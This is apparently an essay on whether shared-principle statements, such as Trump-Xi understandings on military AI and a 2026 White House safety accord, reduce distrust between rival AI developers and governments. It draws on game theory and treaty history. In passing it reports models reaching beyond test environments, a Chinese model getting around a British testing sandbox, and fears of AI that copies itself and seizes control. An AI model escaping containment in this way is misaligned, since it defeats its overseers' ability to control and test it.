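# Do Statements of Shared Principles Reduce Distrust Between Rival AI Developers?

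## Statements of shared principles and the distrust they are meant to reduce

On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use artificial intelligence (AI). The two presidents had met in Shenzhen the day before. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent summarized the agreement as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He referred to AI as SI, short for super intelligence, which has been the US government's official term for AI since September 2026.

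China's account of the meeting is less detailed. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi calls on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control. The report does not mention military decisions or an agreement on AI. Neither account refers to a joint text.

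Even if Bessent's version is right, both armed forces had the same weapons, software and, as far as outsiders know, orders after the meeting as before it. If the sentence changed anything, it changed what each government expects of the other. Rival states and rival companies sign many statements like this one. One view is that agreeing on principles builds enough trust for harder bargains to follow. Another is that the signatories merely put off the questions that divide them, and may end up more distrustful than before once each learns what the other thought it had signed.

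### Principles, commitments, confidence-building measures and treaties

A shared-principle statement is a public text or a declared understanding in which rivals affirm common aims or values without fixing who must do what by when. It is easy to confuse with three other things. A specific commitment is a promise of a defined act or limit, precise enough for others to tell whether the promiser kept it. A confidence-building measure is a practical step, such as advance notice of military exercises or a hotline, that makes a rival's conduct easier to read. A treaty is an agreement that binds states under international law. Here is the Shenzhen principle in all four forms (the wording is invented):

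- Shared principle: "Humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI."
- Specific commitment: "From 1 January 2028 our forces will not fire a missile at a target chosen by an AI system until a named officer has approved that target and signed a log."
- Confidence-building measure: "If an AI system under our command fires without an order, we will tell you over the hotline within an hour."
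- Treaty: "Each Party shall require an officer to approve every target that an AI system selects, and shall open its approval logs to the other Party's inspectors twice a year. This Treaty enters into force when both Parties have ratified it."

A general who let software pick five hundred targets and then pressed one button could claim to have honoured the principle, but he would plainly have broken the commitment. The hotline promise lets both sides automate as much as they like, as long as they admit it when something goes wrong.

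Confidence-building measures date from the Cold War. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley research group, cites past examples such as direct lines between capitals for nuclear crises, foreign observers at military exercises, and rules for encounters between hostile navies at sea. The measures it proposes for AI include crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, and joint exercises in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Shoker and colleagues favor such measures because few parties need to negotiate them and because they can start small and grow into formal rules, but note that governments can also drop them easily. Their definition covers informal and one-sided steps, and on a loose reading a joint declaration would qualify. A narrower definition that excludes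 declarations is more useful here, because part of the question is whether a declaration alone can serve the same purpose as a practical measure such as a hotline.

A statement's precision is separate from its legal force, since states can ratify a vague article and a company can make an exact promise that no court will enforce. Many texts mix these qualities. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covered in Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), is voluntary and two pages long, but its signatories accepted a measure as concrete as an outside audit.

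### Where distrust comes from

Distrust here means the belief that a rival would exploit one's restraint instead of returning it. It differs from dislike, since two governments can loathe each other and still each expect the other to observe a ceasefire. Distrust can also be correct, and then a statement that weakens it does harm. A remedy for one doubt may do nothing for another, so it helps to ask what a distrustful government or company is unsure about.

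One side may doubt its rival's aims. Shoker and colleagues cite France's Defence Ethics Committee, which in 2021 advised the government to continue research into autonomy in weapons, partly because an enemy state or terrorist group would probably use autonomous weapons against French troops. The committee could reach this advice without thinking such weapons desirable. Bessent reasoned similarly in the interview where he announced the Shenzhen understanding, saying that American AI laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

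A government may doubt what the agreed words mean. A human is "involved" if an officer approves each target, but also, in some sense, if a commander approves a plan in the morning and lets software choose targets for the rest of the day, or if a supervisor watches a screen and can stop the operation. Bessent gave no threshold for a "major" operation either. A government that orders a drone attack on a radar station may consider it minor, while the government that owns the station considers it major. Each could keep the promise as it understands it and still conclude that the other had cheated.

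Diplomats sometimes use vague wording on purpose, a practice called constructive ambiguity, so that parties who disagree can sign the same text. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone did so at Shenzhen, or whether the "joint guardrails" on AI that Trump announced on his return were left vague deliberately. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump had also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), so Chinese officials would probably have trouble working out what sort of guardrails he meant.

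Finally, a government may accept its rival's aims and understand the statement's wording, yet still doubt that it could detect a breach. Verification, or checking that the other party keeps its promise, looks hard here because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but not an officer's approval, and a missile flies the same way with or without that approval. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote that neither side had explained how the understanding would work in practice.

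With AI, even the developer making a promise may not know whether it is keeping it. Shoker and colleagues note that developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it after training. Three signatories of the White House Accord had already disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond the test environments meant to contain them. A rival would struggle to tell such an accident from a deliberate breach.

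A statement of shared principles most directly addresses doubt about aims, because signatories use it to declare their aims. It could reduce or increase doubt about meaning, depending on the drafting. It does nothing by itself to resolve doubt about whether compliance is visible. The obvious remedy is greater openness, but Shoker and colleagues observe that states are often reluctant to enter security agreements that require them to reveal much about their capabilities.

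### The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma

Whether less distrust would lead to more restraint depends on what the rivals want. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models. Suppose two AI companies each have a new system ready, and each can either hold it back until outside testing is finished or release it at once.

In an assurance game, each side prefers mutual restraint but will restrain itself only if it expects the other to. Both companies would most like both to wait, perhaps because a bad accident with either model would ruin the market for both. Each most fears waiting alone while the other takes the customers. So each company will wait or release according to what it expects its rival to do. These expectations determine whether both wait or both release, and either outcome is stable because neither company gains by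 changing course alone.

The companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each most wants to release while the other waits. Releasing wins the market if the rival waits, and at least avoids being left behind if the rival releases too. Each company therefore releases regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than if both had waited.

In the assurance game, distrust is the only obstacle to cooperation, so a reassuring statement is enough if the rivals believe it. In the prisoner's dilemma, they would still be tempted to defect even if they trusted each other completely. Something has to change the order of their preferences, such as a fine, an angry regulator, or the prospect of dealing with the same rival next year, when it can retaliate. The prospect of retaliation works only if the rival can detect a betrayal, which again requires verification.

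The two games are hard to tell apart from outside, because rivals race in much the same way whether they are driven by fear or temptation. Shoker and colleagues say that states are unlikely to limit their own capabilities without guarantees that their adversaries will do likewise. A government in an assurance game would want such a guarantee so that it could safely hold back, but a government in a prisoner's dilemma might ask for the same guarantee intending to take advantage of it.

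A company that intends to cheat may sound the same as a sincere one, since it wants its rival to wait and so has every reason to say that it favours restraint. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. As Bessent describes it, the Shenzhen understanding comes close to that. A costly signal is an act that an insincere party would lose too much by imitating. For example, a company that holds back a finished model for three months gives up three months of sales, which a company only pretending to care about testing would probably not do.

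Bessent said that keeping humans in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. For nuclear weapons this seems right. A government that let software order a launch would risk its own destruction from a software fault, so it has good reason to keep a human in charge whatever its rival does. A statement could then reassure the rival without changing anyone's conduct. Bessent's claim is harder to defend for conventional war. If software that fires without waiting for an officer wins air battles, the side that removes the officer first gains an advantage, and the rivals are in something close to a prisoner's dilemma. Bessent's phrase "major military operation" covers both nuclear and conventional war.

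### The rivals and their statements

There are two rivalries to consider. The first is between frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The leading American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which all signed the White House Accord along with the chipmaker Nvidia. No Chinese developer signed it. The second rivalry is between the United States and China, which compete in AI technology and its military uses. The two are connected, since an American company that is asked to slow down can answer that a Chinese one will not. They differ in how promises could be enforced, which matters for trust. The US government could turn the American companies' common principles into law and punish whoever broke them, but no authority above the United States and China could do the same to them.

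In November 2024, before the Shenzhen meeting, Joe Biden, then US president, and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the point, and that it was unclear whether talks or action would follow. The September 2026 summit in Washington produced more practical measures. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, which are both confidence-building measures, at least in principle.

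| Date | Parties | What they affirmed or announced | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Asia Financial |
| 25 September 2026 | United States and China | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of SI, and a channel for incidents | The Korea Times |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six US companies | White House Accord: internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Mascellino |
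| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Humans take part in military decisions made with AI | The Straits Times |
| 20 November 2026 | Trump, speaking for himself and Xi | Future "joint guardrails" on AI | KJZZ |

### What would count as less distrust

Friendly public remarks are not evidence of trust, because leaders make them whether or not they trust each other. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quoted Xi on a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control.

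Reciprocal restraint is better evidence. One rival gives up something it could have done and wanted to do, and the other responds in kind. The wanting matters because a lack of interest can look like restraint. In November, Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips that US licences allow them. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips.

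Sharing information is also evidence of trust if the party sharing it would rather have kept it private. Shoker and colleagues point out that commercial laboratories often publish their safety research because they can do so without revealing how to make a model perform better. Such publication is welcome but shows little trust. A company would show much more by telling a competitor about a dangerous ability it had just found in its own unreleased model. Likewise, an incident channel becomes evidence of trust only when somebody uses it to report something embarrassing.

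A trusting rival would also prepare less for the worst case. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Since the rule came before the meeting, it cannot show that the understanding failed. Whether Washington loosens or tightens it afterwards will be more informative but still ambiguous, because export controls protect a commercial lead that even a fairly trusting government might want to keep.

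The most direct evidence is a change in what people believe. Surveys of officials or engineers taken before and after a statement can show this, as can private records such as minutes, diaries and intelligence estimates. Officials write these records for their own side, so they have less reason to flatter the rival in them. However, governments often keep such records closed for decades. Historians can read many of them from the Cold War, but researchers studying the statements of 2026 will have to rely mostly on conduct.

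Any of these signs can follow a statement without being caused by it. Leaders are more likely to sign when relations are already improving, and improving relations would produce some restraint anyway. The evidence that a statement had an effect is most convincing when a rival changes course soon afterwards on the matter the statement covered, and records connect the change to the statement.

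## The view that common principles open the way to cooperation

Shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, advised the two governments to work towards a common understanding of the technology before negotiating specific outcomes. People who give this kind of advice usually know that a general statement binds nobody, but they recommend it as a first step for five reasons. Rivals drafting a statement find out that they agree on more than they supposed. They settle on terms that mean the same thing to both sides. They may still agree on what to do even if they will never agree on why. Their officials can keep meeting without looking soft on the other side. Critics can later measure each side's conduct against what it signed.

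### Overlap that rivals did not know they had

Rivals often learn about each other's views from statements written for other audiences. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for American laboratories to pace frontier AI development, the state newspaper China Daily described the idea as a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. An American who read only that might miss Beijing's own worry about losing control of AI, which The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces to a safety framework issued under China's internet regulator in September 2024. The framework's drafters could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. Brian Tse, who runs the research group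 Concordia AI, told CNA, in a report under the same headline, that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently.

The most developed attempt to write down such overlap is the Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the first meeting in April 2025. Eight scientists, from institutions including Berkeley and Tsinghua University in Beijing, circulated a draft and revised it over several rounds of comments. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, along with Chinese universities and research institutes. The next edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) followed a meeting in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant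 Group and Huawei, none of which was on the 2025 list.

Song and colleagues use the term "area of mutual interest" for research and information that developers would gain by sharing, even with competitors. It covers risk thresholds (the level of danger at which a developer must act), evaluations of risk, standards for managing it, and some verification mechanisms. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards. Bengio and colleagues add more detailed proposals, such as common filters to keep weapons-related material out of training data and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI. They also describe managing the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, as a shared international interest. They think competitors would give up little or nothing by doing much of this, except where it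 involves sensitive intellectual property.

One could object that the people in Singapore did not represent the rival developers. Contributors to the 2025 text spoke for themselves, not for their employers, and Bengio and colleagues say the text is not a policy document. A researcher at Anthropic and a researcher at Tsinghua can agree that a test is worth running even if neither has the authority to share the results with the other.

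Agreement on a list of risks may also conceal disagreement about which ones matter. *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, a 2026 column in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is of people using AI to tear society apart, rather than of a rogue machine. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, goes further in *人工智能的最大风险是什么?*, a September 2025 essay on the greatest risk from AI. She calls a unified consensus on governing these risks "neither achievable nor necessary" and would rather see different models of governance compete. The most damaging point against this part of the case seems to me to come from Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, who thinks that China takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

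Supporters reply that rivals can cooperate on the principles they share without agreeing on how to rank them. The Straits Times columnist, despite her doubts, wants Beijing to cooperate on the threats that both sides can agree on. This argument is good when the danger comes from a third party, such as a criminal gang using a downloaded model, because neither government has to admit to being the danger. It is much weaker when each government sees the other's progress as the danger, because each can then take "AI must stay under human control" to mean that the other should slow down.

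### Words before rules

Liu Chong directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which has links to China's Ministry of State Security. On 28 September 2026, three days after the Washington summit produced its plan for an AI dialogue, he published an article on where the dialogue should start. According to Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, a Vietnamese account of the proposal, Liu wants the two countries to begin with a common understanding of new risks and gradually build trust. He thinks AI changes too fast for a fixed line between safe and unsafe, so he proposes a system that tracks how risks change and matches the response to them.

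That system needs terms that officials, companies and researchers in both countries understand in the same way. Liu asks them to settle when a model has a dangerous degree of autonomy, when its behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow down or stop training. He does not ask the two countries to adopt the same AI policies or share core technology. In Choi Heon-gyu's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean report on the same article, Liu puts mutual understanding ahead of writing comprehensive rules all at once.

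This idea has American versions. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also recommends that the two governments establish a way to define urgent safety concerns.

Supporters of shared principles want to clear up a real confusion over terms. In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned of an "intelligence explosion" that could threaten human survival, but jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase as a looser "intelligence burst". The two governments also differed over the technology's name at the September summit. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while Beijing said it respected the American choice of term and that the matter needed more discussion.

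A shared definition would also be of immediate use for the summit's incident channel, which has little value until both governments know what to report through it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. To do this, they would need to answer Liu's question about security incidents.

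Definitions are hard to agree on because they decide who has to do what. If "dangerous autonomy" depends on how long an AI agent can work without supervision, the burden falls on whoever has the most capable agents, which for now mostly means American companies. If the definition also counts how easily a stranger can download the model and remove its safeguards, Chinese developers have more to worry about. Liu's article illustrates the difficulty, since he combines his call for neutral terms with a demand that American companies disclose more about their closed models. Negotiators could easily end up arguing about rules while claiming only to define terms.

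Liu would presumably answer that a scale is easier to accept than a line, because nobody has to concede in advance that a particular model is over it. That argument has some merit, but people can also agree on definitions when little depends on them. The Singapore Consensus includes a glossary covering terms from "alignment" to "artificial superintelligence", but Song and colleagues say that it only records how they use the words and that they do not claim their definitions are better than others. Much more would depend on an agreed point at which a company must stop training. To define that point precisely, the two governments would have to negotiate most of a specific commitment. I therefore expect common vocabulary to help sooner with reporting accidents than with limiting development.

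### Permission to meet, and a standard to criticise by

An official who proposes calling a rival ministry has to justify the call to suspicious colleagues. If the two countries' leaders have publicly endorsed a common aim, the official can cite it. Some Chinese writers think meeting matters more than the agenda. Li Yan, who runs CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, argues in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* that it would be a major positive signal if the two countries sat down to talk, whatever the topic.

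The record since 2024 gives only modest support to this view. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the two governments last held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, more than two years before she wrote. Biden and Xi affirmed human control of nuclear decisions six months after that dialogue, but no official dialogue on AI followed. The change of administration in Washington two months later is an obvious explanation, so the episode shows that a new government can ignore the permission to cooperate that its predecessor gave, but not that such statements never lead to cooperation.

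Unofficial meetings, meanwhile, went on without needing much permission. In *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and colleagues at Tsinghua count 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019 between their centre and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Each side has also published three reports on AI terms. The talks began under Trump's first administration and continued under Biden and into Trump's second term.

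Meetings may also do no good. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes that past efforts turned into energetic airings of grievances, or that unrelated disputes derailed them. Godek and Elmgren give the best reply in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, where they argue that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going if they meet regularly, stick to a narrow subject and both find it useful. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers from the two countries discuss safety at sea. China cancelled those meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, but the officers had a forum to return to and met again in 2024. However, a statement of principles does not supply practical arrangements such as a schedule and a narrow agenda,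 and at most makes them easier to propose.

A statement of principles can also create a standard for criticism, including by people who took no part in negotiating it. If a government has endorsed human control of weapons, journalists, legislators and its own officers can quote that endorsement when they criticize its conduct. Dissidents in the Soviet bloc used the human rights passages of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 in this way.

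Critics of this idea say that vague principles can't show when anyone has broken them, and that rivals will use them mainly against each other. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, is an example of the second problem. A Chinese researcher and a Cambridge researcher led the work, with the stated aim of fostering consensus and mutual trust. Within a few pages, the report accuses "some countries" of seeking strategic advantage through export controls and technological blockades, and blames a zero-sum mindset for the shrinking space for cooperation. Most American officials would recognize this as a reference to the United States, and would probably hear the appeal to common interests as part of the complaint.

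Defenders can answer that a vague principle still rules out flagrant violations. If a navy sank a ship because nobody was watching the software, its government could hardly claim that a human had been involved. I think this is right, but such cases are a small part of what rivals fear from each other. Knowing the right standard is also not enough to make people meet it. Bengio and colleagues write that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and they call for stronger incentives and accountability alongside better research.

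### Agreement on acts without agreement on reasons

The philosophical support for starting with common ground comes largely from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In his 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, he argued that judges and citizens with incompatible beliefs can often agree on what to do without agreeing on the deeper reasons. For example, one supporter of a law to protect endangered species may believe that humans have duties to other living things. Another may want stable ecosystems because people depend on them, and a third may hope that a rare plant will yield a medicine. If they had to agree first on whether nature has value in itself, they would never pass the law, but they can vote for it together without settling that question.

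Sunstein also thought that when the theory is left open, people who lose on a particular point are not told that their whole view of the world is wrong, so they can go on living with the winners. He thought it also lets a society change its mind later without abandoning everything it has agreed.

*Bridging the Gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, applied the idea to two groups of AI researchers who disagreed about which problems deserved attention. One group was concerned with present harms such as biased software, and the other with the long-term dangers of much more powerful systems. Stix and Maas proposed that the groups work together on policy projects that both had reason to want, while each kept its own view of what mattered most.

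The United States and China could make a similar bargain over escaped AI agents. The two governments could promise to tell each other within a day whenever an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital network in the other. Neither would have to accept the other's account of why AI is dangerous. China might sign because it distrusts American companies. Its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. The United States might sign because it wants to know what Chinese models can do. It also has reason to want warnings, since a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around a British testing sandbox in August.

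But this is an agreement on an act, while a statement of shared principles is usually an agreement on a principle. Sunstein himself distinguished the two. People can accept a general principle and disagree about what it requires in particular cases, as when everyone opposes murder but not everyone thinks that abortion is murder. He called such agreements incompletely specified, and "Humans should stay involved in military decisions" is one example. Someone who cites the endangered species law in support of the Shenzhen understanding is therefore using an argument for a different kind of agreement.

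Some evidence suggests that the subjects on which governments share principles are not always the most promising ones for talks. After Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI risks, researchers at Tsinghua considered what the talks might cover. In their article, translated in CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, they found that the two governments already had some consensus on basic principles for military AI. But they expected more fruitful discussion on other subjects, such as the social effects of AI and its use against crime and terrorism.

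Defenders can reply that incompletely specified agreements are also useful. The people who draft a constitution may endorse free speech without settling whether it protects a particular insult, and judges work that out over the following century. This reply is fair where there are judges, as there are for American AI companies. But the United States and China would have to specify the principle themselves, and each would have a strong incentive to read it in its own favour.

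Broken promises also carried less risk in Stix and Maas's case. If one group of researchers contributed less than it had promised to a joint project, the other lost some time but did not have to fear that its partner would use the pause to overtake it.

### From Vienna to Montreal

Supporters of agreeing on principles first also cite a famous success. In the early 1980s, governments were negotiating over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that scientists suspected of destroying the ozone layer. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict their use in sprays, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. Each proposal suited the side that made it, because the United States had already banned most CFC sprays and European manufacturers had capacity to spare.

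They could not settle this by March 1985, so the Vienna Convention covered only what they could agree on. The parties promised to take "appropriate measures" against harm from changes to the ozone layer, to cooperate in research and to exchange information. The convention did not require anyone to make less of any chemical, but it set out how the parties could add protocols with firmer obligations. The conference also passed a resolution calling for continued work on a CFC protocol, to be adopted in 1987 if possible.

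The following year delegates discussed the science and possible controls at informal workshops, before formal negotiations resumed in December. In September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and required industrial countries to halve it by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties strengthened the protocol to require a full phase-out.

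The optimists recommend this sequence, and it took only two and a half years. How much the principles contributed is less clear. The Vienna Convention was a binding treaty with a procedure for adding protocols, which is more than most statements of shared principles offer. Two months after its adoption, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, endorsed international limits. After those events, governments might have reached a deal even without the convention. But because of the convention, they already had a process under way when the news arrived and did not have to spend a year arguing about whether to start one.

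The ozone negotiations also involved rivalry. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that some Europeans suspected the United States of using the scare to help American companies that had substitutes ready. China Daily's complaint about Amodei resembles that suspicion.

The stakes were very different, however, because a country that gave up CFCs did not become easier to attack. Cutting its own use made sense for the United States even if other countries did nothing. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) cites official estimates that the benefits to Americans of acting alone, mainly in cancers avoided, would be many times the costs. The country's best choice did not depend on trusting anyone, so it was in neither an assurance game nor a prisoner's dilemma, unlike an AI company deciding whether to hold back a model.

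Compliance was also easier to judge, because a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, in plants whose output governments could count. The protocol penalized refusing to join by restricting trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside it. Chemists could identify a CFC by its formula, so the negotiators did not have to argue over the definition. Liu, by contrast, is still asking the two governments to agree on what makes a model dangerously autonomous.

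## The view that they postpone disputes or deepen distrust

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, drew a less hopeful lesson from the Montreal Protocol. They point out that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before governments ratified it. They also cite the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that the protocol recorded reductions polluters were already prepared to make. This conclusion applies to the early cuts, not the full phase-out agreed in 1990, but it raises the possibility that other agreements also record only what the parties were already prepared to do.

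Critics of shared principles make two complaints that are easily confused. One is that a statement has no effect, because the parties promise only what they would have done anyway. The other is that it does harm, because the parties understand it differently and later accuse each other of breaking it. Both complaints can be true of the same sentence only if it changed what the parties expected of each other but not what they intended to do.

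### Promising what one would have done anyway

By the mid-1990s some lawyers and political scientists had found that states keep most of their international agreements, although hardly anyone punishes those that don't. Downs and colleagues call these scholars the managerial school. Its members, among them Abram and Antonia Chayes, blamed most breaches on unclear wording, on governments that lacked the means to comply, or on social and economic changes beyond anyone's control. They recommended better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness. If they were right, rivals could safely make agreements now and add enforcement later.

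Downs and colleagues accept the finding but not the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt her district's orchestras. She goes to fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a richer district, counts the wrong notes, and finds few in either. Since her own orchestras rehearse 75 percent less, she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that an orchestra short of practice can choose easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments also choose what to agree to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

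She needed a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose "depth of cooperation", which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, some famous arms agreements were shallow. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The 1979 treaty from the second round required real cuts in launchers, but it allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

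They also explain why deeper agreements should need more enforcement. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent agree to cut them equally, and each can cheat until the other retaliates by raising its tariffs again. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of keeping the agreement. A threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever cannot protect a cut deeper than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on assumptions about what each government wants and how much it cares about the future, but the pattern is not specific to tariffs. A statement of principles that requires no definite act is a very shallow agreement, so even a perfect record of compliance with it would mean very little.

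The White House Accord of September 2026 also looks shallow. It recommends outside audits, board oversight, monitoring of models during training and use, and an internal team to check that monitoring. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post hostile to the large developers, claims that every signatory already had all four. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, reports more cautiously that many of the executives' companies were already taking the steps. He sees one advance on the commitments that companies made to the Biden administration in 2023, a promise to embed outside experts who could raise the alarm during development. But Anthropic and OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators two weeks earlier, so the accord added almost nothing for them, though it may have added something for Meta or xAI.

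A former official of the US committee that screens foreign investments made a related point about the accord's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, and nobody can verify what a company believes. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies agree to meet regularly to set standards. On a strict reading, a company could break the accord only by failing to attend those meetings.

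### Do agreements ever change conduct?

The managerial school's best counterexample is about oil tankers. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but for over twenty years crews dumped three to thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 negotiators changed the rule to require separate tanks for ballast water. These tanks cost money and took up cargo space, so owners had strong reasons to avoid them, yet almost all complied. The agreement plainly made owners do something they would not have done otherwise.

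Downs and colleagues don't dispute that, but they point out that port authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost to the operator of some $20,000 a day. Both sides can cite this example, although it offers little support for broad principles. Crews ignored the principle that ships should not pollute the sea for decades. Owners began to comply once they had to install equipment that an inspector could check.

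Members of the International Monetary Fund can formally accept an article that forbids them to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. In a 2000 study, Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the Fund had encouraged governments to accept the article only once they were ready to comply. When she allowed for this, most of the apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that were alike before some of them accepted the article, and still found an effect. Even if Simmons and Hopkins are right, they studied a precise legal obligation that the Fund's staff monitored.

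One weakness of the sceptical argument is that almost any evidence can be made to fit it. Sceptics can cite shallow treaties as support and attribute the depth of other treaties to their penalties. Downs and colleagues admit that the arms cuts agreed around the end of the Cold War were large and had few enforcement provisions, but doubt that they were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system whose behaviour would have been the comparison was disappearing. They also concede that changes in ideas, prices and domestic politics have produced more international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A defender of shared principles could reply that such statements are meant to spread ideas. Downs and colleagues answer that nobody knows much about how to change a government's preferences deliberately, whereas the effect of penalties is at least roughly understood.

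### How a vague text can leave rivals worse off

A statement does harm only if somebody relies on it. Suppose two invented signatories of the White House Accord, Alder and Birch, each have a new model nearly ready. The accord recommends an outside auditor, but, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes, it does not settle what the auditor must test or who will do the work. Alder takes the recommendation to mean that auditors should finish testing before a release, so it holds its model back for six weeks. Birch takes it to mean a yearly review of procedures, has one booked for March, and releases on schedule.

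By its own reading of the accord, Alder thinks Birch broke a promise. Having just lost six weeks of sales, it is unwilling to treat the release as a misunderstanding, and it publicly accuses Birch of signing to make others wait. Birch believes it kept its word and sees the accusation as an attempt to use a safety pledge to hurt it commercially. Its lawyers advise it to tell Alder less in future. When the next models are ready, neither company waits. Without the accord, Alder would have regarded Birch's release as ordinary competition.

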